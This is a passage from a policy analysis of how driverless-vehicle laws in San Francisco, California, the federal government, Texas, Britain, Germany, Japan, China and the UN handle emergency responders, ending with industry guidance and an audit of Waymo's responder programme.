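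In July the city attorney was still drafting the measure, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect before the end of the year. There seems to be no public report that the board has voted on it. The state's new law doesn't require such a fee or take away a city's other enforcement powers, so the proposal will have to rest on powers San Francisco already has.

### The federal letter and what followed

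In the United States, the federal government usually regulates how vehicles are built, and states regulate how people drive them. This division is less clear for driverless cars because the way they drive is part of their design.

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal road-safety agency, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles, listing cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones (NHTSA, 2026). He rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

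That phrase comes from ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards caused by gaps in a design rather than by a failed part. It matters because NHTSA can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, and the phrase makes it harder for a company to argue that a car has no defect because it behaved as designed. But the letter imposes no requirements. Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that it names no company and sets no performance standard. Morrison asked developers to bring solutions to meetings that the agency would schedule by the end of the month. Their proposals do not appear to be public.

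NHTSA's regular data are a poor basis for following up on ignored orders. Its standing reporting order requires companies to report crashes, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 alleged crashes of driverless systems in the second half of 2025. That order doesn't require companies to report a car that stops in front of an ambulance without touching anything, so the agency would have to learn about it from a city, a journalist or the company.

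On 30 July, three weeks after warning companies to stop obstructing fire crews, NHTSA announced a package that mostly makes it easier to put driverless vehicles on the road. The agency allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 taxis a year for two years. The taxis lack the manual controls that federal standards assume, so fire crews cannot drive them.

The approval also lets NHTSA control how the vehicles operate. Vehicles like the Zoox need an exemption from the federal standards, and under its new approach the agency attaches operating conditions that it can change as problems appear. It could, for instance, require a brake release that firefighters can reach from outside. But NHTSA may lose this power. It is rewriting the standards so that vehicles without manual controls can meet them, and it expects that exemptions may then become unnecessary, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department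 to AV Developers*.

The agency is also preparing its first major guidance for driverless vehicles since 2017, which will cover responders among other subjects, and in March it began work on binding performance requirements. The law requires such a standard to be practicable and objective, so that two laboratories testing the same car would reach the same result. A requirement to "obey a police officer" is too vague to meet that test. Requirements to "remain stationary while a door is open" and "release the controls within 60 seconds of a request" would be much easier to test, and would help responders more than another general promise of cooperation.

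Representative Kevin Mullin's bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would turn the letter's contents into legal duties. It would require a 24-hour hotline that answers within 30 seconds. Officials could close an area to driverless vehicles for up to 72 hours, an improvement on California's geofencing clause, which has no time limit. Companies would have to send standardised rescue information to every responder agency where they operate and update it within five days of an important change. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for supporting responders, and could seek civil penalties from companies that broke the rules. San Francisco's leaders support the bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

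### Could federal law cancel the state's rules?

Preemption is the principle that valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. Under the specific version Congress wrote for vehicles, once a federal safety standard governs an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical.

Inside Global Tech singles out two of California's requirements as open to challenge: the two-way voice device and a visual indicator that shows when the automated driving system is on. Both are vehicle equipment, which NHTSA normally regulates. Senate Bill 1246's requirement that remote staff be able to put certain vehicles in neutral looks open to challenge for the same reason.

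The challenge seems fairly weak for now, because no federal standard covers how a driverless car communicates with a police officer. A company could still argue that a state rule obstructs a deliberate federal policy. The Supreme Court accepted such an argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), blocking a lawsuit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a range of options. But NHTSA has not decided that companies should be free to leave out a voice link, and it has told them to improve how they deal with responders.

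California's requirements to staff a telephone line, send a technician and follow an officer's directions are easier to defend legally, because they govern how a fleet operates on public roads. The legislature evidently had this argument in mind when it declared, in the opening findings of Senate Bill 1246, that licensing drivers and controlling traffic are matters of traditional state power.

Federal action could quickly limit what states may require. If NHTSA adopts performance requirements that cover emergency scenes, California could not set stricter ones on the same point, even if the federal requirement was weak. In July 2026 the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, also asked Congress for a voluntary national programme with "preemptive authority" over state laws. Companies reasonably object to meeting fifty sets of equipment rules, and responders would also benefit from having one kind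 of switch everywhere. But Congress should not cancel the state rules before the federal ones exist, because that would leave a period in which nobody could require a company to answer responders' calls.

### Texas and other countries

Texas has taken a lighter approach than California. According to EMS1, its 2026 rules require a company to get a state licence and file an emergency response plan. The state can suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public. State law treats the company as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, so police in Texas can write an ordinary ticket, whereas police in California write a notice. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017, so Austin can log incidents and question companies at council meetings but cannot do what Chan has proposed in San Francisco.

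In Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operator takes responsibility for a vehicle that travels with nobody in charge on board. The Act also covers how the police may stop and seize such a vehicle. Regulators will be able to issue compliance notices, impose fines and withdraw licences. Before a company may carry passengers under the Act's separate permit scheme, the authorities must consult the emergency services likely to be affected. Much of the detail depends on regulations, and the government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

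German law deals most directly with a car that must break a traffic rule to get out of the way. Under the 2021 amendments to the Road Traffic Act, a human called the technical supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor may approve. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. Germany's traffic code already gives a police officer's directions priority over every other rule, so a supervisor who approves a path across a solid line on an officer's order is on safe legal ground. The weakness of this procedure is that relaying the officer's order through a remote supervisor takes time.

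Japan has allowed driverless services under a police-run permit system since April 2023. The operator appoints a supervisor, who may work remotely, and staff who can go to the scene. If a vehicle stops driving itself, the supervisor must immediately check whether an officer's instruction or an approaching emergency vehicle requires it to move and, if so, arrange for it to be moved. California will require something similar in 2028. In Japan, the prefectural public safety commissions that oversee the police also issue the permits, so a company that ignores officers may have to answer to the authority that decides whether it can operate.

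China has relied on pilot schemes and city rules. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations hold a vehicle's owner or manager responsible for traffic violations when there is no driver. National guidance from 2023 lets driverless taxis use remote safety staff if there is at least one for every three vehicles. Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars. The Chinese ratio would do much to prevent the queues that formed during San Francisco's power cut, but few American companies would accept the cost.

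In June 2026 governments at the United Nations adopted a regulation on automated driving and a matching global technical regulation, with China, Japan, European countries and the United States voting in favour. The UN regulation lets participating countries recognise one another's approvals. The United States has not joined that system, and its vote for the global version commits it only to considering the rules through its own procedures. NHTSA's summary of the January draft lists requirements for driving performance, safety management, testing, a safety case and monitoring after vehicles enter service, but none of these headings is specifically about responders. A car that performs the whole driving task should respond to an officer's signal, but national and local lawmakers still decide who may give that signal and what happens if the car ignores it.

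| Place | Who may order | Channel | How fast | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since July 2026 | Dispatchers, police, other responders | Emergency line, voice device, geofencing message; override where fitted | 30 seconds to reach a human, two minutes to redirect the fleet | Notice of noncompliance; loss or restriction of permit |
| California, from July 2028 | The same, plus traffic and parking officers for some orders | The same, plus a technician at the scene | Technician leaves immediately | The same, plus penalties of up to $5,000 or $10,000 |
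| Mullin's federal bill | Emergency officials | Hotline, geofence notice | 30 seconds, two minutes | Civil penalties |
| Texas | Police and others with authority over traffic | As set out in the company's plan | No general limit | Traffic ticket; suspension |
| Britain | Police | Mainly the licensed operator | Left to regulations and licences | Compliance notice, fine, loss of licence |
| Germany | Police | Technical supervisor | No limit in seconds | Fine; loss of approval |
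| Japan | Police | Supervisor, staff sent to the scene | Immediately | Suspension or loss of permit |
| China (Shenzhen) | Traffic police | No single national channel | No national limit | Traffic penalty for owner or manager |
| UN regulation | Left to national law | Left to national law | Left to national law | Loss of vehicle approval |

California is unusual in setting time limits in seconds, which a dispatcher can check with a watch. Germany and Japan are clearer about which person must act on an officer's order. A good law would set limits in seconds and make clear who must act.

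### Industry guidance and the audit of Waymo

Before most of these laws took effect, companies relied on guidance that they had helped to write. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of developers that works under an affiliate of SAE International, issued AVSC-I-01-2024 on interactions between driverless fleets and responders. This voluntary guidance gives companies a common idea of what a responder programme should contain, and auditors can check a programme against it, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

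In 2024 the inspection company TÜV SÜD assessed Waymo's responder programme, and Waymo announced that the programme was consistent with industry standards. Such an assessment can check whether a company has written procedures, training for local crews, an emergency line and a secure way to release the controls. Waymo had all four, and they were worth checking because a fire department can't inspect a company's remote operations itself.

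But having an emergency line does not prove that somebody will answer it when 800 cars need help at once. A review of the programme also could not establish how often the cars would recognise an officer's hand signals. Waymo's line later failed San Francisco's dispatchers twice in 2025, and in March 2026 several of its cars in Austin ignored police officers' hand signals.

These failures don't show that TÜV SÜD made a mistake, because a programme can match the guidance and still break down under a load nobody tested. The same could happen under the new laws if regulators accept a company's certificate in place of a trial. NHTSA is now paying for a three-year, $5 million partnership with the SAE affiliate to help develop a national performance standard, so the industry's guidance may shape what becomes compulsory. That work should include timed exercises with real dispatchers. Meanwhile, San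 Francisco could ring each company's emergency line at random times and on New Year's Eve, and publish how long a human took to answer.
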